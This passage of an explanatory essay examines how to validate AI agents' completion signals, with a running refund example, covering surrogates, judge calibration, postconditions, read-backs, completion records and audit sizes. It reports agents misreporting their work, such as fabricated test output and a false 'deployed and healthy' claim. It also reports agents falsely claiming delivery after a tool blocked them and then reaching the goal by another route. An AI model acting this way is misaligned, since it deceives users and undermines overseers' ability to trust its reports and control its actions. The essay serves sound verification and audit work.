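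This result is reassuring because the rule did not rely on a bad surrogate, even though the measurements were fairly precise. It provides little evidence about whether better scores would work, because a clear headline isn't necessarily one that people click. It also can't show how well the rule performs when changes are shipped, since none were.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, used the same archive to study a more ambitious substitution, in which a language model's predictions replace the users themselves. They identified two conditions that are together sufficient for such a test to recover the effect on real people:

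- *Surrogacy*: the model's prediction meets Prentice's first condition, after accounting for background data.
- *Comparability*: the relationship between predictions and real responses is the same in the new test as in the human data used to estimate it.

The researchers looked at 417 tests in which one headline was phrased as a question and the other was not. Questions lowered the real click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The click rates GPT-4o-mini predicted for each headline showed a drop of only 0.045 points, 39% of the real effect. The researchers then used the human data to learn how the predictions corresponded to real clicks.

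| Method | Share of the human effect recovered |
|---|---|
| Raw predictions | 39% |
| Linear correction | 48% |
| Boosted trees | 62% |
| Random forest | 68% |

Persson and colleagues write that the two more flexible methods close the gap. The remaining difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the best estimate still misses about a third of the effect. A product team could get the direction of a change right and still underestimate its size.

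The researchers also propose a test that can disprove surrogacy using past experiments. It compares the average real response with the average corrected prediction in data not used to fit the correction. The linear correction failed this test, and the two flexible methods passed. Passing doesn't guarantee that a correction will work for a new kind of change, which may affect people in a way the model's predictions miss. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* therefore describes the predictions as valid "only by assumption, not by design", and adds that an update to the language model may invalidate an earlier correction. It also notes that headlines are a nearly ideal case, since language models are trained on a great deal of text about what makes people click.

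### Checking a cheap judge against a better one

Landesberg and Narayan offer a more practical way to detect a surrogate that no longer works. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, score every response with a cheap judge and a small sample with a more expensive one, which they call the oracle. They use the sample to learn a function f that predicts the oracle's score Y from the cheap score S and features such as the response's length. For each new version of the system, they then collect a few more oracle scores and test whether the average prediction error is zero:

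E[Y − f(S, X)] = 0,

where X stands for the additional features. If the test fails, the team must estimate f again or stop reporting absolute scores for that version.

The test used 4,961 user prompts and five versions of a chatbot, one of them deliberately unhelpful. Without any correction, the cheap judge ranked 90.9% of pairs of versions correctly, but its 95% confidence intervals never contained the true score because they didn't account for the judge's bias. The recommended correction raised ranking accuracy to 94.4% on average, and with a suitable method for calculating the intervals, about 95% of them contained the true score. In the largest test, using oracle scores for 5% of the responses gave 99% ranking accuracy at one-fourteenth of the cost of scoring them all.

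The error test also flagged the unhelpful chatbot, which the corrected judge overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The three other new versions passed. In a separate experiment on programming problems, where unit tests supplied the correct answers, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own solutions by 0.065. Landesberg and Narayan therefore advise against letting a model judge itself without such a check.

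The oracle in the main experiment was GPT-5, also a language model. The results show that a cheap judge can learn to imitate a more expensive one, but not that either can accurately judge whether a user got what they needed. If GPT-5 marked a false claim that a refund had gone through as true, the correction would train the cheap judge to make the same mistake. For a refund agent, the oracle would have to be something like a bank record or a customer's confirmation.

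### Better evidence from live products

Some companies have found that scores can predict live results. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) compared predictions with A/B tests of Meta's AI assistant. Their raw score came from a model trained to predict whether a user would soon return. They adjusted this score using earlier experiments, then tested the method, without further changes, on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. The adjusted score never predicted a significant effect in the wrong direction, while the raw score did so 31 times. F1, which combines the share of predicted effects that were real with the share of real effects that were predicted, was 81.1% for the adjusted score and 34.3% for the raw score.

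This is strong evidence that a surrogate can work when a team calibrates it on relevant experiments. But agreement was weaker when the two versions had similar capabilities, as they usually do when a team edits a prompt. Meta uses the score to choose which changes to test first and still relies on A/B tests to decide what to launch. The outcome was engagement, which could be misleading for a refund agent because a customer who returns to ask where her money is would count as engaged.

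*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong correlation between scores on simulated conversations and live results at the bank Nubank. In A/B tests of an agent that handles card deliveries, the net share of customers who would recommend the service was 37 percentage points higher than with earlier versions. The paper also notes that a team can raise the agent's satisfaction score by handing difficult cases to humans. A live outcome can therefore be a misleading surrogate too. *A/B Agent* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between a language model's overall ratings of product strategies and their A/B results, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.45.

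Medical chatbots are a less encouraging example. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a trial in which language models identified 95% of conditions from complete descriptions written by doctors, but people who used the models identified only 34%. Replacing those descriptions with patients' own questions and allowing several rounds of conversation explained 31 points of the gap. The researchers attribute the other 30 to factors that better test conversations cannot capture, such as how people act on the advice. In another study the paper describes, health workers liked the notes they wrote with a model's help but did not get better at deciding which patients to test.

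### Where the analogy with medicine breaks down

These studies tested product scores and predictions, not agents' completion messages. The mathematical results about surrogacy and noise should still apply, because they hold for any two effects that meet their assumptions. The numerical thresholds do not transfer, so a refund team would have to estimate its own from past changes. It is only an inference that the method would work well for completion signals.

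Agents also differ from drugs because developers can train them towards the signal. Reinforcement learning can teach an agent which reports earn a reward. A completion signal might predict refunds well in past data but stop doing so once developers optimise for it. Evidence from before that training is then unreliable, even if the model, tools and customers otherwise stay the same.

Software also changes faster than biology. Blood pressure affects the heart in much the same way from one decade to the next, while a company may replace its agent's model several times a year. A record of 200 past changes could be out of date before the team finishes collecting it. People may also write different prompts when they get a new model, according to *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), so a comparison on fixed prompts may not rank two models the way a live test would.

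But faster experiments also make it easier to keep the evidence current. Meta's A/B tests take seven days, while a trial that measures survival can take years. A shop with 1,000 refund requests a day could gather the 7,600 it needs for the hypothetical comparison above in about eight days, then wait another month for late returns. If it found a problem, it could switch back to the old agent immediately.

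The most important difference is that a company can often directly observe the effect it cares about. In medicine, even a perfect record of deaths requires a comparison group, because a doctor can't know whether a particular patient would have survived without a drug. A shop can check whether a delivery address has changed without a comparison group, usually by making one more tool call to read the address from the database. In such cases, relying on "request accepted" as a surrogate saves almost no work. Surrogate validation is more useful for effects that arrive late or that the company can't see, such as the credit on a customer's bank statement.

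## What makes a completion signal trustworthy?

If a shop's software can read a delivery address from the shop's own database, it can check whether the address changed instead of inferring the change from an accepted request. The check helps only if someone has stated exactly what the software should find, and if it provides information that the original reply did not.

### The postcondition

A *postcondition* is a statement about the world that must be true if the action worked. The idea comes from program verification. As *StateMirror* (2026) explains, any input that satisfies a program's precondition should lead to an output that satisfies its postcondition. For the $80 refund, the postcondition could have four parts:

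- The payment has exactly one more refund than before.
- The new refund is for $80.
- It goes to the card or account the customer paid with.
- Its status is not "failed" or "canceled".

Each part rules out a different mistake, such as a duplicate or a wrong account. The first part needs a count of refunds from before the agent acted, because otherwise an older refund on the same order could be mistaken for the new one.

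An incomplete postcondition lets many errors through. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested checks of increasing strictness on 500 wrong tool calls. A check of the field names alone accepted 437 (87%). Also checking the tool and the argument values reduced this to 187, and only an exact match rejected all 500.

The postcondition should exist before the agent acts, because someone who writes it afterwards can fit it to whatever happened. *Veritas* (2026) enforces this order by having software write the checking program from the task and the starting state before any attempt.

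Writing the check early doesn't make it correct. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) describes a system in which a language model turns the user's goal into checks that must all run and pass before the agent can report "done". One weaker model turned a request for a file called "hello.py" into checks on "hellopy.py", and reduced a list of five kinds of unsafe file path to a single test. The agent passed these checks and wrongly reported success. A person can write the postcondition for a common action like a refund once and reuse it, but Mansoor and colleagues point out that each new kind of task needs its own.

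### The read-back

A *read-back* is a separate observation made after an action to check whether the postcondition holds. *LedgerAgent* (2026) keeps a record of what its agent has observed and never updates it from the reply to a change request. After a refund, for example, the agent must look up the order again. In Mansoor and colleagues' software, a check can return true, false or unknown, because an update may not be visible yet.

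The observer should be independent of the agent. *Bounded Loops* (2026) requires the completion signal to come from somewhere the agent cannot reach, citing evidence that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. A second observer adds little if it shares the first one's mistakes. *A Self-Improving Agent that Grows its Own DSL* (2026) planted 138 bugs in small programs and compared each program's output with a reference version's. The comparison caught every bug when the reference was independent, but missed 129 when the reference contained the same bug.

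A read-back can also be a proxy, depending on where the information comes from.

| Source of the read-back | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| A cache (a temporary copy kept for speed) | It shows the new address although the main database rejected the change |
| A copy of the database that lags behind | It shows no refund although one exists, so the agent pays again |
| The service that made the change | It logs each refund before sending it to Stripe, then returns its own log entry |
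| A stand-in for the real system | The test passes, but the real system behaves differently |
| The wrong version or object | The check passes on something the agent did not change |

The last two happen in ordinary coding work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes an agent that reported a fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check had passed for the previous version. Another agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real services and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung when the user tried it immediately afterward.

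Timing also matters, because many programs show a change on screen before they save it. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate software through its screens, therefore counts a task as done only once the change has taken effect. For some tasks, the agent must first press a button such as "Save" or "Apply".

*Antigravity bug* (2026), a user's report to Google's AI developer forum, describes a false completion message from Antigravity, Google's coding tool. In May 2026, the user reviewed seven proposed file changes, clicked "Accept all" and then read that the work was complete and its new tests were passing. Six rounds of checks on the disk and the version history found that neither of the two new files existed anywhere on the machine, including the one that was supposed to contain those tests.

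This is one user's account of one session, not an investigation by Google. When the user asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had mistaken staged changes for saved ones and invented the test output. That explanation is more text from the same model, so it doesn't establish the cause. The tests may have run on a temporary copy of the files, or they may never have run. Either way, the user had to search the disk to find out that the changes hadn't been saved, because the user had only the agent's report of the test results.

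### Testing the check

A team can find out whether a check works by giving it runs that it knows to be wrong. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) sets out a procedure for this:

1. Replay a correct run and drop the task if the check rejects it.
2. Add a known error to the run, such as an extra purchase.
3. Look at the final state to confirm that the error took effect.
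4. Run the check, which should now fail.

Without the third step, a pass might only mean that the planted error never happened.

Known errors are particularly useful for exposing checks that compare an agent's work only with itself. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) found that many automatically extracted checks had this weakness. If a refund agent misreads $80 as $8, refunds $8 and reports $8, such a check passes because all the agent's figures agree.

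A high pass rate is no substitute for these tests. In a system described in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026), 99.5% of completion checks with a known result passed. However, 1,784 of the 1,801 recorded checks came from synthetic runs or other activity outside production, so the pass rate provides almost no evidence about performance on real tasks.

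### A completion record for the refund

Even a good check supports only a claim about what it observed. A *completion record* keeps the claim together with its evidence and its limits. Forty seconds after the refund request, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The shop has submitted an $80 refund |
| Furthest state observed | One new $80 refund at Stripe, status "pending" |
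| Evidence | The refund's identifier and details, from a new lookup |
| Observer | The harness, reading from Stripe |
| Time | 3 March, 14:02 |
| Still unconfirmed | The credit on the customer's statement |
| Next checks | 17 March and 2 April |

The evidence behind a completion signal has to cover the specific claim being made. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) tested whether different kinds of evidence could settle 12 claims about agent evaluations. Neither transcripts nor generic signed receipts settled any of them, because both lacked details that the claims depended on. Similarly, a signed receipt for a refund request could prove who sent the request and when, but not whether Stripe had already refunded the payment.

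It also matters who wrote the evidence. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates "attested" evidence, such as a file or database record that the checking software has read, from "asserted" evidence, such as the agent's closing message. Asserted evidence can suggest where to look but cannot confirm a requirement by itself. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites a related result by Zhao and colleagues, that a record written only by the party being audited cannot show that it is complete. Protecting such a record against tampering doesn't help, because the agent may have left something out when writing it. *Record Sufficiency* also calls for records to state what they do not establish, which is the purpose of the "still unconfirmed" field.

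An agent's run can end before the task does, so the agent must be allowed to report "pending" or "could not check" instead of "done". The "retrieval_status" line gave agents an honest alternative of this kind in Sethi and colleagues' tests. *Gamma* (2026), a system for controlling robots, applies the same idea to actions. A claim that a step is complete stays pending and has no effect while the evidence is inconclusive, and the software checks it again at every step until the evidence settles it or the run ends.

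For the refund, the later checks could change the record as follows.

| What the check finds | Status of the record | What the customer hears |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe lists the new refund | Pending | "We have submitted your refund. Expect it within 5 to 10 business days." |
| The lookup times out | Could not check | "We requested your refund but could not confirm it. We will check again today." |
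| The customer confirms the credit | Closed as received | Nothing more |
| No return by 2 April, no word from the customer | Closed as "no return recorded" | "If the refund has not arrived, please tell us." |
| The bank sends the money back, even after the record has closed | Reopened | "Your bank returned the refund. Please check your account details." |

The shop needs to store this record outside the agent's task, because a finished A2A task can't be reopened. The record also needs an owner, such as a scheduled program, because the agent that made the claim will no longer be running.

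### Checks before an action

Some checks try to prevent a wrong action. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 14% to 18% of agents' steps in simulated airline and shop tasks changed anything, but taking too many or too few of those steps was strongly associated with failure. Their software reminds the agent of the relevant rules before such a step and asks the user to confirm it. The table shows the share of tasks completed on a corrected version of the benchmark.

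| Model | Airline, without and with SABER | Online shop, without and with SABER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 58.5% → 78.2% | 66.9% → 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% → 82.0% | 81.4% → 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% → 80.3% | 82.3% → 81.0% |

The weakest model gained the most, but Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse on the shop tasks. For Qwen3-Thinking, the reminder and the confirmation each raised the airline score by about 10 points. The confirming "user" was another language model playing a customer with a set goal. Real customers may approve a request without reading it, which would reduce the benefit. Confirmation also can't show whether an approved refund went through.

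### Checks after an action

Checks run after a task differ mainly in the information available to them. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested one on τ²-bench in which the model that had done the task decided whether it was complete. The model read at most the last eight messages and had no access to the database. On shop tasks, the check rejected 83 of 137 failed runs (61%) but also 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). The share of all runs that ended in an accepted failure fell from 57% to 21%, at a cost of less than one cent per run. On airline tasks, the check again rejected 61% of failed runs, but also 7 of the 17 correct ones.

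This result looks much better than that of the judges in Advani's study, but the two tests differ. Zhang and colleagues counted any run that ended normally as a claim of completion, so some of the failures their verifier rejected may have been runs in which the agent said it had failed. Those are far easier to catch than confident false claims of success.

The verifier's rejections would also be wrong more often with a better agent. More than half of the runs in this test had failed. If only 7% had failed and the verifier's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about four in five of its rejections would be mistakes.

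A check is more reliable when it has access to the actual state. Sun and colleagues' verifier can take screenshots and also read files, databases and settings after the agent finishes. They compared it with a judge that saw only the task and the final screenshot.

| Test environment | Failed runs accepted by the judge | Failed runs accepted by the verifier | Runs the verifier decided |
|---|---|---|---|
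| Android phone apps | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% |
| Desktop computer | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| Scientific software | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% |

The verifier gave no verdict in the remaining runs, and the error rates count these as rejections. It rejected about 80% of agents' false reports of completion across the three environments. In one case, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. The judge accepted the run, but the phone's media database showed the extra clips.

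A further test on the phone apps isolated the benefit of reading stored data. With the screen alone, the verifier could decide 45% of runs and left the rest open. When it could also read files and databases, it could decide 82%, and the number of failed runs it accepted stayed at three.

Mansoor and colleagues' simulation suggests that checking after a fault matters more than what the agent does next. Agents that retried without checking completed about 58% of tasks and caused duplicates in 42% of runs. Agents that checked but never retried completed 80% and caused duplicates in 20%, compared with 72% and 28% for agents that checked and retried if necessary. The simulation was small and this comparison covered only one task, so the difference between the last two groups could be due to chance.

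### Evidence for each claim

A report can mix true and false statements, so some systems check it claim by claim. Yang and colleagues read 435 work reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. The earlier study of coding agents found severe misrepresentation in 2% of sessions, but Yang and colleagues used a much broader measure, which counts a report if it contains even one wrong number.

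Their detector uses GPT-6 Astra to extract each claim from a report and compare it with the log of the agent's work. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. One false alarm came from an agent's statement that an installation command had created a file. The command normally creates that file and had succeeded, and the file had not existed before, but the detector flagged the claim because nobody had looked at the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the agent's inference.

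Whether that objection is excessive depends on the stakes. A missing file of this kind is easy to recreate, but the same inference about a refund would mean reporting that the money went out because the command succeeded. The detector also relies on the agent's logs, so it can show that a claim lacks support but not that a supported claim is true.

In Deng's *Goal-Autopilot*, an agent cannot report "done" unless every check in its plan has run and passed. With this rule, 10 of 1,050 runs (0.95%) ended in a false report of success, compared with 263 (25%) for a similar system without it. But the agent with the rule stopped without a result in 928 runs and solved none of the 50 real software repairs in the test.

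The improvement is smaller when measured as a share of success claims. The strict system reported success correctly in about 80 runs and the other system in 293, so false reports made up about 11% of the strict system's claims and 47% of the other's. Most of the drop in false reports from 25% to 1% came from attempting much less. In 93% of the stalled runs, an automatic review had rejected the plan before the agent started work. A developer who wants an agent to work unattended overnight might accept less completed work in exchange for fewer false reports, but a support desk could not.

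### How many completions to audit

None of these checks catches every false completion, so a team still needs to measure how many get through. It can do this by auditing a random sample of the tasks marked complete. Choosing tasks at random helps the sample represent the ones nobody checks.

Finding no failures doesn't prove that there are none. If a share p of completions is false, the probability that n audits find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this probability is 5%:

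(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 100 clean audits, the rate could still be 3%. To bound it at 1%, the team needs about 300 clean audits, or a larger sample if it allows for some failures.

| False completions found | Audits needed to bound the rate at 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
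| 3 | 773 |

The team has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans for 299 audits, finds a failure and keeps auditing until the numbers look acceptable, the 95% confidence no longer holds. The first row requires the fewest audits but is the hardest to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, well under the limit, would get through 299 audits without a failure only 22% of the time.

Small audits give only a rough estimate of how often agents' completion reports are accurate. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten fixes that agents had reported as complete and found the promised code in the stated file for six of them. The 95% interval around that 60% runs from 26% to 88%.

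The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every false completion. If the auditor catches only a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(n × s). With s = 0.8, the team needs 375 clean audits instead of 300. An auditor who checks refunds on the first day will miss any that a bank returns later, so the audit has to wait until about day 30.

A problem in a small group may not show up in the overall figure. If 5% of the shop's refunds go by bank transfer, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 of them. Even if all 15 pass the audit, the upper bound for that group is 18%, so a team that worries about bank transfers should sample them separately.

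An audit result applies only to the system that produced the sample. It no longer supports a claim about the current system after a change to the model, a tool or the prompt, or a change at the payment provider. Repeating 300 audits after every prompt edit would be impractical for many teams. A reasonable compromise is to rerun the planted errors first, audit about 60 completions before a wide release, and continue to 300 while the new version is in use. If the first 60 are all clean, they bound the rate at 5%.

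Continuous audits can catch unannounced changes. If the false completion rate rises to 5%, 59 audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one false completion. At ten audits a day, that takes about six days, plus the time it takes for the outcomes to become known.

### Cost and delay

Checks use computing power and make users wait. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), agents with added planning and verification used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text used to price model use. Sun and colleagues' verifier took about 97 seconds per run in one set of tests.

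A team can reduce the work of verification by checking only the steps that change something. For example, looking up a refund takes one request and no language model. For harder cases, Advani would reserve direct checks of the environment for high-stakes tasks and use the lightweight text detectors elsewhere.

Missed errors also take time to fix. In the coding sessions Yang and colleagues studied, when users challenged a false claim, resolving it typically took three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of agent time. Zhang and colleagues' figures work out to about two cents of computing for each false completion their verifier stopped. That excludes the cost of having staff review rejected runs, and stopping a false completion doesn't undo a refund the agent has already issued wrongly.

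An agent can avoid most of the delay by reporting the stage it has reached and updating the user later. This doesn't help a customer who has to decide today whether she can spend the $80.

### Effects nobody can observe, and effects nobody should

The shop can ask customers about credits it can't see, but those whose refund went missing may be more likely to answer than those who received it, so the replies may overstate the failure rate. Calling a random sample of customers and following up with those who don't respond reduces this bias. If a customer never replies, the shop can't learn whether the credit arrived and should close the record as "no return recorded".

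Sometimes the evidence exists but looking at it would be intrusive. Few customers would think it proportionate for a shop to access their bank accounts to confirm refunds. The shop can instead ask, "Did you receive $80 from us?", which gets the information it needs without revealing anything else. The completion record can then hold the answer and its date instead of a copy of the bank statement. However, an outside auditor can no longer verify the answer from the record, so more privacy means weaker evidence.

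### Checks that change what they check

Opening an email to see whether it arrived can mark it as read, and a test login can lock an account. Developers can test for such side effects. *StateForge* (2026) compares the state of its simulated systems before and after running each tool meant only to read data, and requires the two to match. Sun and colleagues limit their verifier to a fixed list of read-only commands and compare the stored data it inspects before and after it runs. They also make it read the clipboard last, because reading the clipboard disturbs the screen.

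Some results can be fully tested only by using them up. An agent that issues a single-use discount code can confirm that the code exists but can't redeem it without making it useless to the customer. Testing a second code gives useful evidence that the system works in general, but doesn't confirm that the customer's code works.

### Agents that learn to satisfy the check

Training an agent against a check can make the check less reliable. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent tried to deliver audio clips without permission and the tool blocked the delivery. In one run the agent apologised, and in the other it claimed to have delivered the clips. In both runs the agent later obtained permission and delivered the clips by another route. Both received full reward because the check covered only the final state, so training on that reward would not discourage the false claim.

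The best way to make a completion signal trustworthy is to score the agent's statements as well as the result, keep the check's code and data where the agent cannot change them, and never train on the audits. These steps make cheating harder and leave the team with one measurement, the audits, that training has not directly shaped.

Auditing completions doesn't entirely prevent false reports of success, because audit results still influence which versions of an agent a team releases. Over many releases, this can favour agents whose errors the audit tends to miss. A shop that always audits refunds against Stripe's records would gradually come to miss refunds that fail at the customer's bank. Switching between methods, such as calling customers one month and tracing payments with the bank the next, makes this less likely. If every method depends on records that the agent can influence, the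 audit cannot detect the false reports, however many completions it covers.
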